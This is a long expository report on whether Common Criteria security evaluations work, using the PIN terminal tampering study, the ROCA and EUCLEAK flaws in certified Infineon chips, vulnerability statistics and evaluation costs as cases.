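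Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, with the owner's consent, and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection. According to *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, their question-and-answer page about the study, recording and analysing transactions took a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment and some experience of digital design.

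Visa had approved both models. Its rules on tampering accepted a terminal that met any one of four conditions:

- Defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal.
- An attempt to insert a PIN-stealing bug would not escape detection.
- Inserting a bug would take more than ten hours.
- Inserting a bug would cost more than $25,000.

APACS, the British banks' trade association for payments, had also approved the Ingenico model. The APACS protection profile required terminals to resist the addition of "any PIN tapping device", either by detecting it with high probability or by responding automatically. Drimer and colleagues concluded that neither model met any of Visa's four conditions, and that the Ingenico also failed the APACS requirement.

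### "Evaluated" but not certified

The Ingenico terminal was "Common Criteria Evaluated" in a narrow sense. APACS had a protection profile, which the sec-certs certificate catalogue lists as *APACS PIN Entry Device, Version 1.37*, under the UK scheme at EAL4+ from July 2003. A laboratory licensed for Common Criteria work then examined the terminal, and APACS itself approved it on the basis of the laboratory's report. No national scheme reviewed the evaluation, and the terminal had no Common Criteria certificate. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the UK scheme, did not know about the device.

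The standard and its methodology are public, so anyone can use them for a private evaluation. GCHQ told the researchers that it would object to a false claim that a device was "Common Criteria Certified", but not to the word "evaluated". Few people outside the field would notice the difference, and the official website published certified products under the title "List of evaluated products". One of the researchers had seen the banks' expert witnesses in a court case rely on a terminal being "certified".

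The researchers asked which laboratory had done the work and whether they could read its report. APACS refused both requests. It said that evaluations had to take place under non-disclosure agreements and that it knew of no credible evaluation process that published its reports. VeriFone (2008), which had acquired the Dione product line, also refused to release the report or name the laboratory that did that terminal's Visa evaluation. It said that such reports contain detailed proprietary design documents.

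That is a good reason to withhold design documents, but a weak one to withhold the laboratory's name or a summary of its findings. Common Criteria certification treats the two differently. GCHQ told the researchers that reports on certified products must be public. In practice, this means the certification report, not the laboratory's full record. A certificate would therefore have given the researchers the security target, a summary and a government body to complain to.

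Secrecy also affects customers who dispute a withdrawal. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) reports that banks ask courts and adjudicators to accept certification as evidence but often do not disclose the evaluation reports. A customer's expert then cannot check whether the evaluation covered the kind of attack in dispute.

### How the industry responded

APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the terminals in use. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. It also said that criminals had compromised very few British terminals and that banks had detected those frauds quickly. The researchers pointed to two pending criminal cases in which the defendants were accused of stealing eight-figure sums.

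VeriFone said it was not aware of any failure of the system and that Visa's requirements had already gone through two revisions since the evaluation. It said it would consider giving the researchers newer terminals if their university became an accredited laboratory. Ingenico did not answer the researchers' questions. Dunn (2008), Visa's senior vice president for fraud management, wrote that the paper contained nothing about terminal security that Visa did not already know. Dunn also complained that the researchers had not made clear how much effort the attacks required.

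Dunn's complaint is partly justified, because the researchers reported how long it took to attach a tap but not how long they had needed to find the weakness, and a full attack potential score would count both. But two of Visa's conditions concerned the time and cost of inserting a bug, and the researchers had inserted one in minutes. The APACS argument about simpler frauds concerns how much money the weakness was likely to cost. It does not justify the approval, because the profile required terminals to resist tapping whether or not criminals preferred other methods. If Visa already knew about the weakness, it had left the approvals in place anyway.

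### The argument from incentives

Anderson had already argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical shortcomings do. In 2009, Anderson and Fuloria applied this idea to security certificates in *Certification and Evaluation*, with the PIN terminals as one example. Murdoch and colleagues took up the same theme in 2012.

The argument begins with buyers who cannot judge quality. In an example that Anderson and Fuloria take from the economist George Akerlof, half the used cars for sale are reliable and worth $2,000 each, while the other half break down constantly and are worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $1,500. Owners of reliable cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality falls and the price drops towards $1,000. Certification can prevent this if it shows buyers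 which cars are good. The terminals support this part of the argument, because shopkeepers and cardholders had no practical way to assess the internal wiring and depended on the approvals.

Certification works less well if vendors choose the laboratories that evaluate their products. A vendor has reason to prefer a laboratory that charges little, works fast and asks few questions. Stricter laboratories lose customers, so competition can lower standards. Under the Orange Book, NSA engineers evaluated the products. This avoided the conflict of interest, but a vendor needed a government sponsor and the evaluation often took two to three years.

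The PIN terminals only illustrate this step. Drimer and colleagues list vendor-funded evaluation among the causes of the failure, but nobody outside the industry knows why the vendors chose their laboratories, what they paid or what the evaluators tested. The other evidence for laboratory shopping is mostly anecdotal. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. Anderson and Fuloria write that the promoters of a national medical database in Iceland chose a laboratory with little relevant expertise. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019), which drew on 18 expert interviews, repeats the criticism that vendors may pick "easy" laboratories, but cites earlier literature for it. Much of that literature comes from Anderson and a few co-authors, so these papers do not independently confirm one another.

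A certificate can attract sellers of worse products if buying one costs less than improving the product. Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study by Ben Edelman, who found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be malicious as websites chosen at random. Nobody compared approved and unapproved terminals in this way.

Anderson and Fuloria argue that people guard a system less carefully if others bear the cost of its failure. Banks drew up the list of approved PIN terminals, merchants bought from it, and cardholders depended on the terminals being secure. When money disappeared, banks routinely accused customers of carelessness or fraud, and European customers generally had weaker legal protection than Americans.

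The case supports this step fairly well, because the terminals protected the banks' keys better than the customers' PINs and the banks had chosen the cheaper cards. It does not show how much of the loss customers bore. Anderson and Fuloria note that British card fraud rose by half in the three years after Chip and PIN arrived, but a rise in total fraud could have several causes.

### Could a good laboratory have made the same mistake?

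Drimer and colleagues admit that the laboratories may have faced an impossible task. They describe a second attack, which they did not build, that uses a thin circuit hidden inside the card slot. If it worked, perhaps no cheap, compact terminal could meet either Visa's or APACS's requirements. Encrypting the PIN would then be the better remedy, and that decision was up to the banks that issued the cards.

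The knowledge was also scattered. The specifications for the card system, its tests and Visa's additions ran to more than 3,600 pages, and individual banks kept further security decisions in confidential documents. An industry insider told the researchers that the modules of one closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but that their designers had no guidance on how the modules fitted into the overall security design. The researchers therefore proposed a short, public architecture document for such systems, listing the threats, the mechanisms against them, and what each part may assume about the others.

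Such a document would help whoever paid the laboratory. But an unattainable requirement does not fully excuse the APACS approval. If no terminal could meet the profile, the correct verdict was a fail. The laboratory might have been reluctant to reach that verdict because a vendor was paying it, or the evaluators might have overlooked the connection. Outsiders cannot tell which without the report.

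### What schemes do to keep laboratories honest

The designers of the Common Criteria knew that commercial laboratories might compete by lowering standards, and the schemes rely on four safeguards. Accreditation bodies audit laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. National schemes license laboratories for Common Criteria work, and Common Criteria's *Licensed Laboratories* lists them by country. The national scheme reviews each evaluation before issuing a certificate. A laboratory that persistently does poor work can lose its licence.

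GCHQ told the researchers that these controls counter any race to the bottom. The PIN terminal case is not evidence either way, because APACS had bypassed the scheme's review, but it does show that a licence offers little protection without that review. APACS said that any action against the laboratory was a matter for the body that had licensed it, but would not name the country. Outsiders could not identify the laboratory, so it faced no real threat of losing its licence.

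Even inside the system, the threat of losing a licence may be weak. As of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost one. Anderson and Fuloria describe a European dispute in the late 1990s over digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. The British government thought the French design was insecure, but a British laboratory had evaluated the French protection profile. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the government accepted the design because a challenge would have undermined confidence in its own laboratories.

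GCHQ replied that removing a licence is a last resort, and that the absence of removals could equally mean that gentler measures work. This is reasonable, but it needs support from figures on warnings, suspensions and rejected reports, because a scheme that never disciplined its laboratories would also have removed no licences.

### Terminal approval today

The payment industry has since added the missing review. In 2010 the French cybersecurity agency certified a protection profile for PIN devices as part of an effort to harmonise European payment security (ANSSI, 2010). Some payment devices then received genuine Common Criteria certificates. A Payment Express device held one from September 2016 to September 2021 at EAL2, with an additional requirement for security at the developer's site, according to its sec-certs entry. According to the scheme's report, also in sec-certs, the European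 recognition agreement, SOGIS, covered the vulnerability analysis designed for payment terminals, but wider international recognition did not. A buyer outside Europe could therefore rely on recognition of the general checks, but not of the analysis most relevant to tampering.

UK Finance's *Card terminal security and accessibility* explains that British terminals now need a certificate from Common.SECC, a consortium that the UK formed with the German Banking Industry Committee. Applus+ Laboratories' *Common.SECC security evaluations* describes it as a private scheme that acts as its own certification body and reviews both the security target and the laboratory's reports. Laboratories must have SOGIS accreditation for this type of hardware. So a second organisation checks the laboratory's work, but the banking industry still runs the scheme on cardholders' behalf.

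UK Finance's *Scheme Description and Approvals List* (2024) warns that the industry's approvals are "not a guarantee of security" and are valid only on the day of the evaluation. Terminals need reassessment at least every six years. An approval normally does not cover the payment application, which a vendor can replace after the evaluation. UK Finance strongly recommends certifying the application separately but does not require it.

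### Evidence since 2020

Recent evidence on whether oversight works is thin and mixed. Patel found that the boundary in one security target was expanded to answer the certifier's objections, which shows that reviewers sometimes force a correction. Patel also cites a target whose revision history records that some requirements were removed and components were later added, but this shows only that the claims changed during the evaluation. Neither example shows how many mistakes reviewers miss.

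The Ivanti case is less encouraging because NIAP had reviewed the evaluation but still relied on the laboratory's word that Ivanti had patched the known flaws. Nothing in the Inspector General's account suggests that Ivanti's payments influenced the laboratory, so the case is evidence of weak review, not of laboratory shopping.

In a direct test, a scheme would send the same product to two laboratories, one chosen by the vendor and one by the scheme, and compare the flaws they found. Schemes could also publish the number of serious flaws found after certification for each laboratory. They would have to allow for the type of product, because a laboratory that accepts difficult products may have a worse record than a careless one that evaluates simple products. Even thorough laboratories miss flaws, so a single missed flaw would be weak evidence that a laboratory was careless.

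Drimer and colleagues proposed paying outsiders to look for such failures. Anyone who found a vulnerability in a product the public had to rely on would receive $10,000 if it was evaluated at EAL3 and $100,000 if at EAL4. The certification body, which is supposed to supervise the laboratories, would pay, so it would have a financial reason to discipline careless ones. It might recover the money by requiring vendors to post a bond. The amounts are arbitrary, and a scheme would need rules on which flaws counted.

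## Certified smart card chips with hidden flaws: ROCA and EUCLEAK

The chips in bank cards, passports and security keys are a fairer test of the full Common Criteria process at its best than the British PIN terminals, which had no certificate. Specialised laboratories attack the chips, national schemes review the results, and most of the certificates are at high levels. Researchers nevertheless found serious flaws in certified chips from Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers, in 2017 and 2024.

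### Why chips are the standard's strongest ground

A smart card can't rely on a locked equipment room, as a switch can, so its chip has to protect its secret keys from anyone holding the card, including a thief. An attacker can gather information through side channels, such as the time a calculation takes, the power the chip uses and the electromagnetic signals it emits. An attacker can also interfere with the chip. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2018) describes how a brief drop in voltage or a laser pulse can make a processor carry out instructions wrongly, which may let the attacker bypass a security check.

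Evaluators are better prepared for these attacks than for most. They share a guide to scoring attacks on smart cards, and they usually work at AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding level of vulnerability analysis. Roche (2024) explains in *EUCLEAK* that manufacturers also limit the chips to a few functions, such as storing keys and signing documents, which leaves less for attackers to exploit and for evaluators to check. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) report in *Chain of trust* that smart cards and similar devices accounted for 32% of all Common Criteria certificates in November 2023, and that 97% of the certificates for these devices were at EAL4 or higher.

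Chip makers also share a protection profile. The German scheme, BSI, certified a new version in 2026, which the industry association Eurosmart describes in *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026). It covers a tamper-resistant chip's processor, memory, security hardware and connections, along with any software the manufacturer supplies. Cryptographic services are one of five optional packages. A companion document uses multi-assurance evaluation to require more assurance for selected functions, such as secure data loading, including a formal model of the security policy. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales sponsored the work. These companies know the attacks better than almost any buyer does, but laboratories will judge their own products against the profile.

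### From chip to operating system to application

The electronic part of a passport consists of several products in layers. One company may make the chip and its cryptographic library, another the operating system, and a third the passport application. In a composite evaluation, a laboratory evaluates the chip first, and the evaluation of each higher layer builds on the results for the layers below. In 2018, for example, a programmable card from the company Feitian received an EAL5+ certificate that relied on BSI's certificate for the Infineon chip inside.

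The laboratory that evaluates the operating system receives the chip's certificate and certification report, the manufacturer's guidance for programmers, and a version of the evaluation technical report written for this purpose. It checks that the operating system follows the guidance and tests the combination, but it does not evaluate the chip again. This saves a great deal of work, but any mistake in the chip's evaluation carries over to every product built on the chip.

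The Minerva flaw illustrates how the guidance can fail. It let attackers recover signing keys from a certified card, the Athena IDProtect, by timing its signatures. The card used a certified library from the chip maker Atmel. The library's security target described "secure" functions and "fast" ones, which had no protection against certain side channels. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the researchers who found Minerva think the card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake. If so, the library's evaluation was sound and the error arose in the layer above, where the composite evaluation should have caught it.

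Evaluation results also become outdated as attacks improve, so the German and Dutch schemes require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in a composite chain every 18 months.

### ROCA: private keys that outsiders could calculate

An RSA key pair, used for encryption and digital signatures, is made from two large secret prime numbers. Their product is the main part of the public key. Anyone who can recover the primes from the product can forge the owner's signature, but for a properly made key this would take impossibly long.

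Finding large primes is slow work for a small chip. Infineon's library used a shortcut and built every prime *p* from the same formula:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

*M* is a fixed, known number, the product of the first few dozen primes (more for longer keys), and "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. Only *k* and *a* are random. *M* is almost as large as the prime itself, so *k* and *a* have to be small. In a 512-bit key each prime has 256 bits, but *k* supplies only 37 unpredictable bits and *a* supplies 62. That leaves 2^99 candidates for each prime instead of about 2^256.

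Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, turned this weakness into a practical attack, known as ROCA. They used Don Coppersmith's method, which recovers a whole prime from half of its bits. A correct guess of *a* reveals more than half, so they could replace *M* with a smaller number, giving up the surplus bits but leaving far fewer guesses to try. For a 2048-bit key, the most common length at the time, about 2^34 guesses remain, and each takes 0.2 seconds on one processor core, according to a presentation by Ansper (2017). Trying them all would take a single core more than a century, but the guesses can run in parallel, so a thousand cores would need about three weeks on average.

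The attacker needs the public key and enough computing power, but not the card. An attacker can also quickly test whether the library produced a given public key, and so can search a large collection for weak keys.

The flawed code dates from 2012 at the latest, and researchers announced the flaw in October 2017, so it went unnoticed for at least five years. One reason may be that the keys worked. The numbers chosen were prime and of the right length, so a test that only generated keys and signed documents with them would have succeeded. The Common Criteria also leave the mathematical strength of cryptographic algorithms to a separate assessment, and a method for choosing primes is close to that boundary. A similar method published by Joye and Paillier uses a random value where Infineon used the constant 65537, and does not have the flaw.

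The evaluation laboratories may also have lacked access to the source code. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the library only in compiled form, "even for certification". Roche, writing about a later patch to Infineon's software, says that the laboratories do see the source code. Both could be right if Nemec and colleagues are referring to companies that certify their own products on Infineon's chips. But the researchers who found ROCA had neither the source code nor the compiled code. They noticed statistical patterns in a large number of keys, and a laboratory with a supply of cards could have collected such keys too.

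Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues used the sec-certs catalogue to link 16 certificates directly to ROCA, and found 119 others that refer to those 16. Some of the 119 products may be safe, because card makers often use Infineon's hardware with their own software. Nemec and colleagues tested 13 payment cards, six of which had Infineon chips, and found no weak keys.

The official list gives no reason when a certificate ends, so it is difficult to trace what the schemes did about these certificates. According to Roche's list, BSI continued to certify at least one chip that had carried the flawed library, the M7892 B11, until 2020. That is defensible because the fault was in an optional library, not in the hardware.

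### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public and private services and to sign documents. On 30 August 2017 the researchers warned the Estonian authorities that cards issued since October 2014 were vulnerable, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017). The warning came weeks before local elections with online voting. Published counts of the vulnerable cards range from 750,000 to 800,000.

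Estonia could have known about the weakness earlier, because on 20 June an Austrian organisation had reported it in a memo sent to all EU member states. But the memo named only two products from a company that built on Infineon's chips, and not Infineon itself. The Estonian card contained a different certified chip with the same library. To recognise the danger, someone in Estonia would have had to work out which library the two products used and then look for it in their own card's documents. The Estonian Information System Authority concluded in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) that notification had failed both from vendors and through international channels.

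Withdrawing every card at once would have disrupted health services, tax services and work within the government. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020) describes how Estonia instead issued a software update that switched the cards to elliptic-curve cryptography, which they already supported and which does not depend on RSA primes. Cardholders could update over the internet because most of the necessary equipment was already in their homes. On 3 November the authorities blocked the old certificates on cards that still needed the update. Officials reported no evidence of misuse, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

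The Estonian agency estimates that at least a billion chips worldwide had the flaw. Few other card issuers could repair theirs remotely.

### EUCLEAK: a secret revealed by timing

Roche's discovery concerned ECDSA, a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. Each ECDSA signature uses a new secret random number, the nonce. Anyone who learns the nonce used for a single signature can calculate the permanent private key.

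For each signature, the chip computes the inverse of the nonce. Infineon's code did this in steps that took different amounts of time for different numbers, and the timing could be measured from the chip's electromagnetic signals. Infineon had disguised the nonce by multiplying it by another random number, but that number was small enough for an attacker to try every possibility. Roche worked out the method on a Feitian card, which could run test programs with known keys, and then extracted a private key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug into a computer or phone to log in.

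An attacker would have to take the victim's key, open its case, measure it for a few minutes, and reseal and return it before the owner noticed. The attacker would also need the password for any website that asks for one. Roche estimates that the equipment costs about €10,000, not counting a more expensive oscilloscope that was probably unnecessary. The calculation afterwards took a day, and Roche thinks more engineering could cut it to less than an hour. Discovering the flaw was much harder. The project lasted two years with long breaks, and Roche gave it up for a time.

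Roche estimates that the flaw survived for 14 years and about 80 evaluations, all at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. The estimate comes from public certification documents:

| Infineon chip family | Years of certificates | Chip models | Certificates | Maintenance updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 2010–2024 | 11 | 41 | 19 |
| 65 nanometres | 2017–2023 | 3 | 19 | 7 |
| 40 nanometres | 2018–2023 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
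| 28 nanometres | 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **19** | **77** | **27** |

Roche carried out the full attack on two products, found strong signs of the same leak in two more, and inferred that the rest were affected because they share a library. Infineon neither clearly confirmed nor denied that all its chips had the flaw. The 80 evaluations were also not independent searches, because the certificates cover only 19 models and, according to Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations. If its evaluators judged the calculation safe in 2010, they had little reason to start from scratch in 2014. Even so, the flaw survived 14 years of repeated expert review, which is strong evidence that repetition adds less assurance than the number of certificates suggests.

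The certification schemes took part in the response. Roche informed Infineon, the affected vendors and the German and French authorities in April 2024 and published in September. Infineon had a working patch by late July. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI then issued three new certificates for Infineon's trusted platform modules (TPMs), the security chips in computers, with corrected software. BSI also announced that the German identity card was not vulnerable, while its analysis of other products continued. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already moved to its own library in May. But owners cannot update older YubiKeys, and Roche expects most chips already in use to keep the flaw until they are replaced.

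Infineon's competitors have had similar problems. The TPM-Fail attack recovered ECDSA keys from a certified STMicroelectronics TPM by timing its signatures. In 2021 Roche's company reported a side channel in the ECDSA code of older NXP chips, which took about ten hours with the device to exploit. These problems seem to arise partly because the task itself is hard, since the code must calculate with a secret without revealing any trace of it.

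### Do higher levels go with fewer vulnerabilities?

These cases cannot show how often evaluation works, because people write about the failures. To look for a wider pattern, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues collected the documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and matched the certificates to the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known flaws and the products affected. Their program accepted a match if the vendor was the same, the version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates and judged 89% of them correct.

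The program found 362 certified products with at least one known vulnerability, and 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The researchers compared assurance requirements with the number and average severity of the vulnerabilities disclosed while each certificate was valid. In the table, 0 means no relationship, and −1 would mean that stricter requirements always went with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

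| Requirement | Correlation with number | Correlation with severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Version control and labelling | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Range of items under version control | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |

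Products certified at a higher level did not have fewer known vulnerabilities, but their vulnerabilities were somewhat less severe. The researchers call this second relationship strong, which overstates coefficients between 0.24 and 0.35. It also doesn't establish a cause. Version control has the highest coefficients, yet keeping good records does not by itself make a programming error less dangerous. Perhaps careful developers both keep better records and make less serious mistakes. The type of product could matter too, because flaws that attackers can exploit over a network get higher severity scores, and US network devices have comparatively light assurance requirements.

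The matching is also limited by the vulnerability database, which is incomplete. Its entry for ROCA at first listed mostly laptops and left out smart cards. The program also counts a flaw in any part of a product, even outside the evaluated boundary. This probably fits what buyers expect, but it means some evaluations are blamed for flaws in parts the laboratory never examined.

The researchers left smart cards out of the correlations. The database contained only two vulnerabilities that matched any certified smart card, ROCA and the NXP flaw, because the industry seldom reports its flaws there. The best available statistics on assurance levels therefore exclude the products that evaluators work hardest on.

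### How references between certificates spread a flaw

In composite evaluation, each certificate's documents name the certificates it relies on. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues used these references in a 2024 study to map dependencies among 5,394 certified products. They found 2,712 references and trained a program to classify each one from the surrounding sentences as showing either that one product reused part of another or that it was the other's successor. The program was wrong about 10% of the time.

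About 62% of smart card products reused part of another certified product, compared with 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. The reuse was concentrated in a few chips. In November 2023, the ten chips with the most dependent products affected 23% of all smart cards with valid certificates. The chip with the most dependent products was an Infineon model with the library that caused ROCA, and 77 other products relied on it directly or indirectly.

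To estimate how far a serious flaw would spread, the researchers examined the most widely used product in each of 14 groups of related certificates. On average, about 70% of the products in a group used that product as a component and would probably inherit any serious flaw in it. The researchers left out the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand. A product might use a flawed chip without using the flawed function.

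Whether such a map leads to an affected product depends on where the search starts. A search from the two products in the Austrian memo led to more than a hundred certificates, but not to Estonia's, because its card had a different chip. The researchers found Estonia's certificate only by starting from every chip with the same version of the library. They had to search this way because certificates name whole products, and the flaw was in a component that several products shared.

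### Do the chips still resist most attackers?

One defence of these certificates is that the chips remain much safer than the alternatives and that only specialists could find the flaws. The first claim is persuasive for EUCLEAK. Roche advises people to keep using vulnerable security keys, because fake websites that steal passwords are a far more common danger than someone borrowing a key and opening it. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024), which covers another login device with the flaw, rates the flaw 4.9 out of 10 for severity.

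The same argument is weaker for ROCA. The attack needed only a public key, so it could be carried out from anywhere and avoided all the chip's physical defences. Its cost still protected most individuals, but not anyone whose signature was worth a few weeks of rented computing to an attacker.

The point about specialists is a better defense of the chips than of the certificates, because AVA_VAN.5 is supposed to establish resistance to attackers with high attack potential, including experts with special equipment. According to heise online, the TPMs met their security criteria only with the updated software, so BSI does not seem to have regarded EUCLEAK as beyond the abilities of the attackers its certificates covered.

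Specialist knowledge also spreads quickly once it is published. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) used the flaw as a case study in how fast others can develop an attack from a partial announcement. CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, reported an improved version of the attack that was more than ten times faster in some cases. Within months of Roche's paper, the security company NCC Group was asked to duplicate EUCLEAK, according to *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025).

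A buyer of certified chips therefore has good reason to trust them against ordinary thieves and malicious software, but should still plan for a flaw that every laboratory has missed. Nemec and colleagues suggest generating keys with two or more independent implementations, so that one mistake is not enough to expose them. Estonia was fortunate that its cards also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, in which Roche later found EUCLEAK. Roche did not test Estonian cards, and they may have used different code. Even if they had the EUCLEAK flaw, switching to elliptic-curve cryptography would have replaced a remote attack with one that required stealing the card.

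## Separation kernels and seL4: what evaluation costs in money, time and paper

Infineon's chips went through about 80 paid evaluations before anyone found the EUCLEAK flaw. Shapiro, who criticized the Windows 2000 certificate, acknowledged in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluation has some benefit and is no worse than other kinds of inspection, "but it is not cost-effective". Whether he is right depends on what vendors pay and what the work achieves. Both differ between ordinary products and separation kernels, the small operating system cores that isolate programs on the same computer from each other. Some of these kernels have certificates near the top of the scale.

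### Published prices

| Period | What the figure covers | Cost | Duration | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid to late 1990s | Evaluations comparable to EAL4 | $1 million to $2.5 million | Not stated | Vendors |
| Early 2000s | EAL2 | $100,000–170,000 | 4–6 months | Laboratories, to NIAP |
| Early 2000s | EAL4 | $300,000–750,000 | 1–2 years | Laboratories, to NIAP |
| 2006 | EAL2 to EAL4 | Up to $350,000 | Up to 25 months | Laboratories, to GAO |
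| 2007 | A typical evaluation | $250,000 | 2 years | Studies cited in the trade press |
| 2022 | Average for a whole certification | $250,000 | Not stated | Academic survey |

The separate ranges for EAL2 and EAL4 later appeared in a computer security lecture at UT Austin, but they do not fit well with GAO's 2006 figures. GAO's charts end at $350,000 and 25 months, and the most expensive EAL4 evaluations in the earlier range cost more than that $350,000 limit. GAO called its figures sample costs, and the sample may not have included a product as large as an operating system.

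Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, attributes the $250,000 estimate to studies cited by Smith, who wrote about government security evaluations. Fifteen years later, Sun and colleagues describe the same number as a recent estimate, so either evaluations have become cheaper after inflation or people have been repeating an old figure. It is safest to treat the number as an order of magnitude, as Patel does with "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Sun and colleagues add that the price depends on the assurance level and on how much earlier work the laboratory can reuse, and that evaluation against a protection profile generally costs less.

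The sec-certs catalogue held 6,788 certificates in August 2026. At $250,000 each, they would have cost about $1.7 billion, which is a rough estimate of the total spending.

The durations are hard to compare because laboratories and vendors measure different periods. According to GAO, laboratories count from signing a contract to finishing testing, while vendors count from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could begin. An EAL2 evaluation that lasts four to six months for the laboratory can therefore take the vendor close to a year, not counting the time spent choosing a laboratory and negotiating the price.

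### Fees, staff time and lost sales

Sun and colleagues divide the cost into laboratory fees, certification fees, external costs and internal costs. External costs can include consultants, and internal costs include the time of the vendor's own engineers. Quoted prices often leave out some of these costs. In 2006, for instance, taxpayers paid for NIAP's reviews, so the laboratories' prices did not include them. NIAP was planning to seek legislation that would let it recover that cost from vendors.

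Vendors have some control over what an evaluation costs. GAO reports that they often include features that agencies do not need in the security target, and then pay to have them evaluated. Products that concentrate their security functions in a few modules can be cheaper to evaluate, because evaluators may be able to examine less of the product. One laboratory told GAO that its evaluations were faster and cheaper when the vendor took an active part.

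A delayed sale can cost more than the evaluation. The organisers of the ICCC, the standard's annual conference, advertised a 2026 workshop by calling certification "where good products go to slow down". Daniel Kent of Cisco complained in FCW's *GAO* (2006) that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved.

Suppose a vendor expects a profit of $50,000 a month from agencies that may buy only certified products. If it spends six months writing documents and the laboratory takes another six, the delay costs $600,000, more than three times the highest EAL2 price in the table. The vendor can avoid some of this loss by starting before the product's release, as one company that GAO visited had done. But the laboratory must then evaluate a product that is still changing, and Patel warns that a new build in the middle of an evaluation can invalidate weeks of recorded tests.

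These costs are hardest on small vendors. A $250,000 evaluation takes a quarter of the revenue from a product with $1 million in sales, but only 0.25% of the revenue from one with $100 million. Smith argued that a company that finds the process too expensive does not evaluate its product, and then nobody benefits. In a survey reported in *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance* (2022), 24.5% of participants strongly agreed and 29.5% somewhat agreed that evaluation costs too much for the benefit it brings to products, and none strongly disagreed. This is good evidence of dissatisfaction, but participants were judging a benefit that, as GAO had found, even the US scheme did not measure.

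### What an EAL4 developer has to write

The table lists the main evidence a developer supplies at EAL4. The last column is a judgement about what a well-run software company would have even without the evaluation.

| Evidence | What evaluators do with it | Would it exist anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Security target | Use it as the basis for every later check | No |
| Security architecture description | Assess how the product protects its own security functions | Partly, in design notes |
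| Complete interface description | Compare each security interface with the claims | Partly; customers need documentation for some interfaces but not all |
| Design divided into modules | Trace each security function to the part that performs it | Partly, and often out of date |
| Source code | Examine a part of it | Yes |
| Tests and results | Repeat a sample | Yes |
| Proof that the tests cover every described interface | Look for gaps | Rarely |
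| Manuals | Set up the evaluated configuration | Yes, except for the special instructions |
| Version control records | Confirm which build they are testing | Yes |
| Description of security at the development site | Check the protection against tampering | Partly, as company policy |

Most of the extra writing therefore links existing material, such as a claim to an interface or an interface to a test. A company that keeps these links up to date has less to do for its next evaluation. GAO reports that later evaluations can be faster and cheaper for vendors that maintain their documents.

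Much of the waste comes from documents written for another purpose. Patel describes vendors assembling an interface description from data sheets, which cover what a product is for but not what each interface does. Other vendors supply a version number without any way to connect it to the software image they sent for testing. The laboratory repeatedly returns the document for the vendor to revise. Patel says this seldom leads to a failed evaluation, but it uses up time and money.

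Sometimes the vendor cannot write the document because it cannot get the necessary information. US profiles require an explanation of where a device's random numbers come from and an analysis of raw output from the source. The source is often part of a chip whose supplier will not describe it, and the software on the device may have no supported way to extract the raw data.

### How much of the money buys paper

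The complaint that evaluation money is spent on paperwork is partly right. Patel reports that each test needs recorded network traffic and screenshots that identify the exact test, build and configuration, and an evaluation can include hundreds of tests. This record is useful because it lets the scheme's reviewers reconstruct what happened, and the British PIN terminals show what can happen when no scheme reviews a laboratory's work. But customers cannot read the record, even though they indirectly pay for it.

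Other documents can expose flaws when somebody compares their description of what the product should do with the product itself. An engineer who has to list every interface of a switch might find a diagnostic port that the developers forgot to close, which no test of the advertised features would have revealed. An evaluator who follows the manual might discover that the instructions leave a default password in place.

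The evidence on how often this happens is old and comes largely from people inside the programme. NIAP officials reported two or three software fixes per evaluation to GAO. As a crude estimate, each fix would have cost between $33,000 and $85,000 in laboratory fees at the EAL2 prices in the table. Whether the fixes were worth that much depends on whether the flaws were trivial or would have let an intruder into a military network, and NIAP had no data on their severity. NIAP also said in the early 2000s that about 40% of evaluated products had gained or extended a security feature. A new feature can be valuable, but it does not show that the rest of the product had fewer flaws.

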